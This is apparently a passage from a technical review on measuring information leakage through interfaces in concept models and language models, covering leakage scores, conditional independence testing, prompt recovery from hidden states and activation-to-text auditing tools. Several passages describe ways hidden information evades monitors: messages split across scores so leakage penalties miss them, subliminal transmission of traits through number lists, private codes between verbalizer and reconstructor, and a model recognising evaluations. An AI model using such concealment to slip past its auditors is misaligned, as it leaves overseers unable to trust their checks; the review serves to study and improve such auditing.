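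But both scores subtract one amount of information from another, and two equal amounts can be about different things. Suppose four equally common species differ in wing colour, which is on the concept list, and tail shape, which is not. The true wing label carries 1 bit about the species. Suppose also that the wing score reveals wing colour and, in its later decimal places, tail shape, each with 89% accuracy. Each contributes half a bit, so the wing score also carries 1 bit about the species. Concept-task leakage is therefore zero, even though half of the wing score's information is about tail shape.

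The subtraction can also give a positive leakage score when nothing has leaked. Suppose two equally common species differ only in wing colour, and the human annotators get the colour right 90% of the time. Their labels carry 0.53 bits about the species. A network that always recognises the colour carries 1 bit, so its concept-task leakage is 0.47 bits, even though it passes on only wing colour. This matters for the bird collection, whose concept labels *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists as both noisy and incomplete. The paper reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 of them used the collection.

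Averaging hides how the leakage is distributed. If one score out of 20 leaks one bit about the class and the others leak nothing, the average is 0.05 bits, the same as if every score leaked 0.05 bits.

### A model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues generated their own data to avoid unreliable labels. Their task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, according to a known rule about body parts. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat, but in one version the concept list omits this distinction and names only the six specific foot shapes that appear in the training data. In the test data, 40% of the robots have one of four other shapes, so every foot concept on the list is false for them.

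The researchers computed both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four kinds of model trained on this list. In another experiment, they tested whether each model relied on information beyond its concept answers. When a user corrects a concept, the new answer replaces the model's output for that concept. The researchers followed the same procedure but replaced the output with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. No answer changed, so any drop in accuracy came from losing the additional information the model had been using.

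| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based concept model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run of each model, and the accuracy changes cover only the robots that the procedure intervened on.

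The scores show almost no leakage in the energy-based model, and its concept outputs do carry little extra information. But the model does not use those outputs to predict the type unless a user intervenes. It encodes the image once and uses that encoding both to score the concepts and to predict the type directly.

The standard model showed the opposite mismatch. Its concept-task leakage was about 30 times that of the energy-based model, yet its accuracy did not change when its label predictor received rounded concept predictions. The researchers had trained that predictor on true concept labels, so it had never learned to use anything else.

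The rounding test usefully examines what a model relies on, but it doesn't measure leakage either. Rounding turns both 0.55 and 0.95 into a yes, which discards the model's legitimate uncertainty about the concept along with any leaked information. The test also covers only the existing label predictor. It did expose a serious problem with concepts that no human had labelled. When CLIP, a network that matches images with text, supplied the training labels for the concepts, the standard method's counterpart lost 11.3 points when its concept answers were rounded and 14.7 points when they were replaced with the correct ones. The correct answers hurt the model because they overwrote the information it had been using.

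### A message split between two scores

Parisini and colleagues' two leakage scores can both be exactly zero even when the concept scores together reveal the class completely. Suppose the list has two concepts, say black wings and a hooked beak. Let the class Y be a fair bit, 0 for one species and 1 for another, that is independent of both concepts. Let r be another fair bit, independent of everything else. In a real network, r could be an irrelevant detail of the photograph, such as whether the bird faces left or right.

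The wing score is 0.1 for pale wings and 0.8 for black ones, and the network adds another 0.1 when r is 1. The beak score works the same way, except that the network adds 0.1 when r and Y differ, which logicians write as r XOR Y. Rounding either score gives its concept without error. The hidden bits are as follows:

| r | Y | Hidden in the wing score | Hidden in the beak score |
|---|---|---|---|
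| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. The leakage scores then come out as follows:

1. The wing score contains the wing colour and r, and neither depends on Y. So I(Ĉ₁;Y) = 0, the same as for the true label.
2. The bit hidden in the beak score is 0 in one of the two rows with Y = 0 and in one of the two rows with Y = 1. So I(Ĉ₂;Y) = 0 as well, and concept-task leakage is zero.
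3. The two hidden bits take all four combinations equally often, so they are independent of each other. The scores therefore share only what the concepts share, and inter-concept leakage is zero.
4. The two hidden bits are equal when Y = 0 and different when Y = 1. A label predictor that compares them is right every time.

Espinosa Zarlenga's version of inter-concept leakage is also zero, since neither hidden bit depends on any concept. Testing larger groups of scores would still miss information that is spread across more scores than each group contains. For example, a network with 20 scores could hide a random bit in each of 19 scores and choose the bit in the last one so that the sum of all 20 bits is even when Y = 0 and odd when Y = 1. Y could then be determined from all 20 scores together, but not even partly predicted from any 19 of them.

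No one has reported a trained network that uses exactly this code, and a label predictor with a single linear layer could not decode it. But joint training rewards the accuracy a model gets from all its concept scores together. If developers penalized these two leakage scores in the training objective, a model could keep its accuracy and avoid the penalty by splitting the message.

### Measuring all the scores together

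Makonnen and colleagues use a measure that does not have this blind spot. They take all the concepts and all the scores together and define leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

This measure is the information that the scores add about the class when every true concept label is already known. In the XOR example, the concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about Y and the scores remove it, so the leakage is 1 bit. The measure is also correct for the four species, where it counts the half bit about the tail.

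They estimate leakage much as conditional probing does, by comparing the loss of a classifier that sees only the true concepts with the loss of one that also sees the scores. They adjust the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy, because overconfidence would inflate the losses.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which they could control the amount of leakage. Each item had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determined the concepts, and the rest influenced both the scores and the class without affecting the concepts. Raising b left fewer features that could leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 values of b, with datasets of 500 to 10,000 items, 50 or 200 concepts, two noise levels and three kinds of classifier, and averaged five runs for each setting.

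The estimates fell in nearly all settings. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Estimates from random forests, another tree-based method, barely changed with the dial and were often negative, which is impossible for true information. In a preliminary test with trained concept models, leakage fell, as expected, as training gave more weight to concept accuracy.

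These tests show that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that its value is right, because Makonnen and colleagues did not compare it with the true leakage in their synthetic data. The estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on that leakage. As with conditional probing, a weak classifier on the true concepts makes the estimate too large, and a weak classifier on the scores makes it too small or even negative.

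Using XGBoost as the classifier also brings back part of the blind spot. XGBoost builds each tree one split at a time, choosing the split that most improves its predictions. In the XOR example, splitting the data by either hidden bit alone gives no improvement, so a tree is unlikely to choose the right two scores among 200 concept scores. A message divided among 20 scores would be much harder to find. A low estimate therefore does not rule out such codes, even though the definition covers them.

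This measure is zero for every model on the bird dataset as researchers usually prepare it, because the concept labels already determine the species. That makes H(Y|C) zero, so the scores cannot add any information about the class, even if they encode the entire photograph.

### Why "nothing extra crosses" is so hard to test

By the strictest definition, a model has no leakage if I(Z;X|C) = 0, where Z is all the scores, X is the photograph and C is all the true concept labels. For a deterministic network, this requires all photographs with the same concept labels to get exactly the same scores. One pair with the same labels and different scores is enough to fail, so almost every model with soft scores fails. If the scores are continuous, I(Z;X|C) is usually infinite, for the same reason as in hidden layers.

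A weaker claim is often more useful, namely that the scores Z add no information about a single property Y once the true concepts C are known. Y could be the class, or something the scores should not reveal, such as a patient's sex. In symbols, the claim is I(Z;Y|C) = 0, which means that Z and Y are conditionally independent given C.

A statistical test raises an alarm when the data look inconsistent with such a claim. The auditor wants a low rate of false alarms, say at most 5% whenever the claim is true, and high power, meaning a high rate of alarms when the claim is false. For ordinary independence, the auditor can easily achieve both by shuffling the values of Y among the photographs many times and checking whether Y is more strongly associated with the scores in the real data than in the shuffled data. This keeps false alarms at the chosen rate for every distribution, and a well-chosen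 measure of association will detect a real dependence once the sample is large enough.

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020), Shah and Peters proved that when all the variables are continuous, no test of conditional independence can both limit false alarms and detect violations better than raising alarms at random. If a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution where conditional independence holds, then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution where conditional independence fails, whatever the sample size.

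The proof works by hiding the dependence in decimal places that nobody would look at. Suppose the concept C is wing length, a continuous measurement, and the auditor wants to know whether a score reveals anything about the bird's weight beyond what wing length reveals.

1. Start with a distribution in which the score does reveal something extra about weight.
2. Change each wing length far beyond the decimal point, so that its remote digits spell out the score to high precision. Then replace the part of the score that the digits do not record with random noise.
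3. In the new distribution, anyone who knows the exact wing length also knows everything in the score except the noise. The score adds nothing about weight, so the claim of conditional independence is true.
4. Samples from the two distributions differ only by tiny amounts. A test could search the remote digits for a particular code, but there are endlessly many codes, and for any given test at least one of them leaves its rate of alarms almost unchanged.
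5. The test may raise an alarm on the new distribution at most 5% of the time, so it can do so on the original distribution only about 5% of the time. The difference can be made as small as one likes, which gives the theorem.

A guarantee for every continuous distribution has to cover even one in which the tenth decimal place of a bird's wing measurement encodes its weight score, though no real bird is like this. Similarly, the guarantees that McAllester and Stratos studied have to cover photographs drawn from a secret fixed collection. In both cases, the auditor can get a stronger guarantee by making an assumption that excludes such distributions.

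Shah and Peters propose a test of this sort, the generalised covariance measure. The auditor trains one model to predict the score from the concept and another to predict Y from the concept, multiplies the two prediction errors for each photograph, and checks whether the average product differs from zero. In large samples, the false alarm rate stays near the chosen level if both models are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their typical errors shrinks faster than 1/√N for N samples. This guarantee doesn't cover all distributions, so the auditor has to justify that the models learn well enough on the data at hand.

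The test also misses some dependence. In the XOR example, each score's hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of Y, so the average product of the errors is zero for both scores. The test would therefore detect leakage no more often than if nothing had leaked.

### Yes-or-no concepts and a million groups

The theorem does not apply to concepts with only a few possible values. If C is a list of yes-or-no answers, many photographs can share the same list, and C has no distant decimal places that could hide information. The auditor can group photographs with identical answers and shuffle Y only within each group. If the claim is true, this shuffling does not change the distribution of the data, so the false alarm rate is correct for every distribution.

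A group with only one photograph contributes nothing, because a single photograph can't be shuffled. Twenty yes-or-no concepts make 2²⁰ groups, a little over a million. If all combinations were equally common, the 11,788 photographs in the bird collection would contain only about 66 pairs with the same values for all 20 concepts. With all 112 concepts, there are about 5 × 10³³ groups.

Real concepts tend to occur together, so real photographs match more often than this. But the matches are concentrated in the common combinations, so the test has little power to detect a leak that occurs only in rare ones. The auditor could merge groups whose answers are similar, but the concepts would then vary within a group, and an association between the scores and Y might reflect that variation instead of a leak. Merging is safe only under an assumption about how Y depends on the concepts, similar to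 those needed in the continuous case.

A test that detects no leak does not show that nothing extra crosses, because a small enough leak looks the same as no leak in any finite sample. With few groups and hard scores, the auditor can use the distribution-free intervals of Stefani and colleagues within each group to show that the leak about Y is probably at most b bits, for some small b. Samples cannot come closer than such a bound to showing that nothing extra crosses.

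### Limiting extra information by design

Almudévar and colleagues point out that training a score to predict its concept does not limit what else the score encodes. To limit this, their minimal concept bottleneck models add random noise to each score and a penalty to the training objective. The penalty compares the distribution of the noisy score for a given photograph, p(z|x), with a reference distribution, q(z|c), that depends only on the concept label. The penalty is large when the score depends on anything in the photograph besides the concept.

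The average penalty is an upper bound on the extra information:

I(Z;X|C) ≤ average of KL(p(z|x), q(z|c)).

This is the bound Poole and colleagues describe for interfaces with known noise, applied separately to photographs with and without the concept. When a user corrects a concept, the reference distribution also provides a principled value to replace the old score.

Suppose the network computes a clean value m between −1 and 1 for wing colour and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reference distributions have the same spread and are centred on 1 for black wings and −1 for pale ones. The penalty for a photograph is then 2(m − t)² nats, where t is the correct centre. A network that always computes the correct centre has no penalty, and a reader who rounds its noisy score to the nearer of 1 and −1 gets the colour wrong only 2.3% of the time. If the network lowers the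 clean value for black wings to 0.8 whenever the bird is over water, the penalty is 0.08 nats for each of those photographs.

Training with this penalty limits how much extra information the scores can carry, but does not measure how much they do carry. An auditor can use the same formula to compute an upper bound from samples. The penalty in this example always lies between 0 and 8 nats. If it averages 0.1 nats over 10,000 new photographs with concept labels, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.1 nats. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that the score carries at most 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits, of information beyond the wing label.

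If the network adds independent noise to every score, the sum of the penalties bounds the extra information in all the scores together. This bound covers messages split between scores, as in the XOR example, because it counts every way the scores depend on the photograph. However, the network must keep adding the noise when it is used, and the bound is tight only if the concepts are predicted accurately. A confident mistake about the wings adds 8 nats to the penalty, so a network that makes such mistakes on 5% of photographs has an average penalty of at least 0.4 nats. Those mistakes count as extra information, as they did in the table of wing scores.

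### The defence of benign leakage

Because real concept lists are usually incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should aim for leakage of a controlled kind. The proposal assumes that the representation of each concept has a part that changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder. The leakage is benign if two conditions hold. Under sufficiency, the remainders together carry all the information about the class that the photograph contains and the true concepts lack:

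I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C),

where R stands for all the remainders. Under localization, the correctable part of each representation carries what the true concept adds about the class, once the other concepts are known. A correction then changes the prediction in the way it should.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the predicted class when every concept is set to its true value. Under standard assumptions, minimizing this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Training for localization directly is probably intractable, because it would require estimating mutual information in high-dimensional representations. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to arise anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than encoding it again somewhere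 else.

The main evidence comes from a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. A leaky model passed the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed values to its label predictor, and its training included the new term. The comparison model passed on only the concept scores, and its label predictor had learned from true concept labels. The leaky model identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, and the comparison model 47.6%. Their concept scores were about equally good: given one bird with a concept and one without, the leaky model gave the bird with the concept the higher score 93.7% of the time, and the comparison model 93.9%.

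Users could also correct the leaky model. Several leaky designs hardly improved, or got worse, when a user supplied the true concepts, but these corrections helped once training included the new term. An ordinary network trained with this term, but without any objective for predicting concepts, also began to respond correctly when researchers set chosen neurons to the true concept values. These results refute the general claim that leakage makes corrections useless.

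The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the comparison model shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two comparison models trained from different random starting points. Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.0. The leaky model therefore gives the named concepts much the same relative importance as the comparison model does. But the measure leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and the leaky model's advantage of 26 percentage points shows that the unnamed values decide many of its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and is less accurate.

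Leakage can also interfere with corrections on unfamiliar inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, an earlier paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, found that leading concept models did not properly improve after corrections when the inputs differed from the training data. Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment shows one way this can happen. With the incomplete list of foot shapes, the extra information helped the concept embedding model before any corrections: it was right 85.8% of the time, against 77.6% for the standard model. After a perfect user corrected the concepts, the concept embedding model reached 87.6% and the standard model 85.7%. Neither beat an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%.

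The embeddings contained the missing information. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointed feet from flat ones with more than 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar feet was 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet.

For an auditor, making leakage benign is a different goal from keeping the interface narrow. Sufficiency requires the remainders to carry a minimum amount of information about the class, but neither condition limits the information they carry about anything else. A model for reading X-rays could satisfy both conditions and still pass on the patient's sex, the hospital and the make of the scanner.

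## Hidden states and tokens as interfaces in language models

A language model has no predefined list of concepts for its internal values to represent. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design, this state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last layer's state at the final token determines a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Information therefore passes through hidden states inside the model and through tokens between runs.

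### Why different prompts give different states

Several steps inside a transformer look as though they must lose information. Attention blends values from many positions, for example, and normalization removes the overall size of a state. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely end in different states. They make four main assumptions:

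- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that around each point it equals a convergent power series. Smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU qualify.
- The developer draws the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of batches.

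Under these conditions, with probability 1 over the initial weights, no two prompts share the same last-token state. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two different prompts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the weights are θ. Since h combines analytic pieces, it is analytic too.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a density hits with probability 0. If there were only two weights, for instance, the zeros would form thin curves or isolated points in a plane and never fill a patch of it.
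3. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding, its initial list of numbers, straight through to the end. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the token from the first position where they differ.
4. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them at once.
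5. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The weights still have a density after each step, so the argument also covers the trained model.

The theorem does not cover weights chosen by hand. For example, if two tokens have the same embedding, any two prompts that differ only in those tokens produce the same hidden states.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. In a second search, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary,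 and again found no collisions.

If every prompt has its own state, the state determines the prompt, and so

I(prompt; state) = H(prompt).

For a million equally likely prompts, this is 20 bits, just as it was 12 bits in every layer of the small tanh network. The value is the same for any model that meets the conditions, whatever its size and whether or not it has been trained. Even with a perfect estimator, an auditor would therefore learn nothing about how such models differ.

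The claim that nothing beyond the intended content is passed on fails just as generally. If the prompt determines the intended content C, the extra information is H(prompt|C), which is above zero whenever two possible prompts have the same intended content. For example, a state meant to convey only the topic of a question also identifies its exact wording, including any spelling mistakes.

### Rounding and corners

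The theorem does not strictly apply to real models, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers. A finite set has measure zero, so the distribution of stored weights does not have the density that the theorem requires. The evidence for real models comes from the collision tests.

Those tests included quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits. With 4-bit and 8-bit weights, Nikolaou and colleagues again found no collisions, and the smallest distances between states were larger than at full precision. But low-precision weights can still produce high-precision states. Rounding the states themselves, as Lorenzen and colleagues did in their small networks, would limit the information much more directly.

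The proof also fails for activation functions that are not analytic. ReLU has a corner at zero and returns zero for every negative input, so the distance h could be zero over a whole region of weights. ReLU transformers may still avoid collisions, because a transformer also carries each state around these functions and adds it to the result. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the activation functions that language models use in practice are all analytic.

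### Recovering the text

Somebody who has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position can work out the prompt. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, uses the fact that each state depends only on the tokens so far:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Add a candidate token, run the model, and compare the resulting state with the observed one.
3. If they match, keep the token and move on to the next position. Otherwise try another candidate.

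SIPIT needs at most a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, although there are about 10⁹⁴ such prompts. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of this length, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. The method tolerates errors in the observed states if each error is smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates. Recovering the prompt from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

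Success in recovering text from hidden states depends heavily on the search method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked with GPT-2, but at each position they adjusted an artificial embedding until it produced the observed state, then tested the real tokens nearest to it. On 10-token prompts from web pages, a quick version of this search recovered 35% of the prompts exactly, the standard version recovered 66.9%, and a slower version that tested up to 10,000 candidates recovered 97.5%. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times as fast as their method. An auditor who had tried only the quick version would have concluded that most of the web-page prompts were safe.

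Most of the errors were in common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. The reader can detect the errors without knowing the original text. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model, correct ones reproduced the observed states almost exactly. By the end of a 10-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times larger if any token was wrong than if all were correct.

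Text recovery can also support a large certified lower bound, because the auditor can choose the prompts. Suppose the auditor makes 200 prompts for GPT-2, each with 10 tokens picked uniformly at random, so each prompt has 156 bits of entropy. If the algorithm recovers all 200, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.5%. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of about 153 bits. An auditor who didn't know the distribution of the prompts could certify no more than about 22 bits from 200 samples, by the theorem of McAllester and Stratos.

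### Ceilings for tokens and states

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17. A hidden state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, about as much as 3,860 tokens.

The ceiling for states also means that the equation I(prompt; state) = H(prompt) must fail for long enough prompts. Beyond 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a last-token state. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, but if ordinary text had an entropy of 3 bits per token, a single state also could not distinguish all ordinary documents longer than about 22,000 tokens. The states at all positions together avoid this limit because each new token adds a state.

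When a model writes text, the chosen token is the only new information one run passes to the next. Software usually stores the earlier states to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. Two models that exchange text can therefore pass at most 17 bits per token. If they exchange hidden states instead, the limit for each state is 3,860 times as high.

The capacity of a hidden state or token is an upper limit, and the information it carries in use may be much less. A state computed from a 10-token prompt carries at most 170 bits about the prompt, at 17 bits per token, however large the state's capacity. A token that the model would have chosen after any prompt carries no information about the prompt.

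Tokens can carry content that no human reader would find in them. In subliminal learning, for example, a teacher model receives a system prompt with the instruction to love cats, then continues lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may start to name cats as its favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem to show that such data identify the teacher's prompt. Different prompts almost surely lead to different probabilities for the next token. A single sampled token reveals little about those probabilities, but with enough samples, the true prompt predicts the numbers better than any other.

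Searching through all prompts is impossible, so Hu and colleagues looked for an approximate answer. They first trained a list of artificial embeddings to replace the system prompt and make the numbers as predictable as possible. They then asked the model to repeat its system prompt and built up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the numbers. With 10,000 samples per dataset, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods never did. The method sometimes succeeded on data that had failed to change a student's preference, so a student's failure to learn a preference is poor evidence that the data contain no information about it.

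### Compressing states into codes

Since the exact information is the same for every model, researchers who want an informative number have to discard something first. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, did this to study whether small language models prepare for tokens beyond the next one:

1. They collected the hidden states computed from a prompt, and the last-layer state behind each token that the model went on to write.
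2. They trained an autoencoder to replace each collection of states with one code from a fixed codebook, and to reconstruct the states from that code.
3. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information from the table.

The results depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code shared the most information with the state used to predict the next token, and only about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later. When the prompt listed the connections in a graph and the model had to write a path from a start to a goal, the shared information did not fade in the same way. On short paths, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first, which would fit a strategy of working backwards from the goal.

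Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also built puzzles with two correct paths and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, they measured how much information the prompt's code shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. In models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, the code shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy on short puzzles, and 1.45 times as much on long ones.

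These patterns partly reflect the compression. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines every later state. The exact mutual information between the prompt's states and any later state would then equal the later state's entropy, regardless of distance. The codes can show a decline because they keep only part of what the states contain. The autoencoder is trained to keep whatever most improves reconstruction, so it may drop small variations that later layers depend on. It may also keep more of the relevant content at some positions than at others, which would distort comparisons between them.

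Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the compression discards information and that the absolute values mean little, and they only compare values within an experiment. Their encoder is a trained network, and its training determines which information gets counted, although they present the method as free of the confounding that a trained probe introduces.

The hidden states for a prompt may also reveal an unchosen path simply because the prompt describes it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) shows that such results can mislead. In one experiment, identifying the option the model had chosen could be enough to find the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of puzzles that differed in how an unchosen path continued, but not in the choice or the model's internal values for the candidates. On these pairs, a probe was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Sion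 does not conclude that models never represent unchosen paths, because a failed probe cannot show that.

### Translating activations into text

An ordinary probe tests for a single property that the auditor chose in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a tool that produces free text instead, using two modified copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives an activation, here a hidden state, and writes an explanation of it in English. The reconstructor estimates the activation from the explanation alone. Training adjusts both copies to make this estimate as close as possible to the original.

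The tool can bring up things an auditor had not thought to test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used it to examine its Claude models before release. On a coding benchmark, the tool's explanations indicated that Claude had recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In another test, an auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% with other tools.

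The verbalizer receives only the activation, so anything an explanation correctly reveals about the prompt must have been in the activation. The accuracy of explanations on questions with known answers therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activation, as a probe's accuracy does. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. For almost every phrasing of the questions, the model answered more accurately from explanations of four to eight activations than from the text itself. The text determines the activations, so the explanations added no information but made the existing information easier to use. The verbalizer may still have worked out some of the answers itself, as a powerful probe can.

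If a text explanation of a hidden state omits something, that is only weak evidence that the state doesn't contain it. A 300-token explanation can carry at most about 5,100 bits, less than a twelfth of what the state could hold, and training does not require the explanation to mention what an auditor cares about.

Free text can also contain false claims, even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. Bazzani and Mossing mention an extreme case, an explanation that repeats the prompt word for word. A reconstructor could compute the activation exactly from this text, but a human reader would learn nothing about the model's processing.

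*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Explanations from a publicly released tool scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, and repeated the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made the score noticeably worse. The true share of claims that reflect the activation is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, a related check detected it only 28% of the time. Still, the score evidently depends on the general subject and hardly at all on the details.

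In small artificial tests where Dingeto knew the true content, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which the explanation used a false word and the reconstructor had learned what it stood for. Most of the effect disappeared when Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with this verbalizer.

A second study, Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), compared true explanations with false ones, using a released tool's own reconstructor to rank them. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original explanation above a fluent alternative that differed in one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Rewording the explanations made little difference,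 so Denamganaï found no sign of private codes in this tool. The false claims were all about the conversation, where a person could check them. The study did not test claims about the model's own reasoning, which are harder to check.

Further training does not reliably solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, explanations revealed less about a book's period and the methods the model used for mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the explanations substantially more accurate, but applying the same rewards throughout training made them vague.

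Scores for guessing a blogger's age stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and changes to the tool's design did not raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about age. But if the model meets the conditions of the injectivity theorem, the exact state identifies the text, so the activations must contain whatever the text reveals about age. That information may instead be too hard for the verbalizer to extract.

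Long transcripts are also difficult to analyze because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this output by averaging the activations over many positions and translating the average. This helped reveal passages in which the model had invented facts, because the signal was present throughout the passage. It made a secret word harder to find, because averaging diluted a signal concentrated in a few positions.

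Developers nevertheless have a growing need for such tools, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Researchers at Anthropic read the explanations for general themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

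Dingeto proposes changing the language model so that an independent probe can check the translations. During training, additional linear outputs predict chosen content from a hidden state, which keeps that content easy to read. In a test on a small language model, a newly trained probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. Dingeto then edited explanations to contain false claims while still allowing the hidden state to be reconstructed well. The probe's success rate on these was 95% with the specially trained model and 51%, no better than guessing, with the ordinary one. The check covers only content that the developer selected before training.
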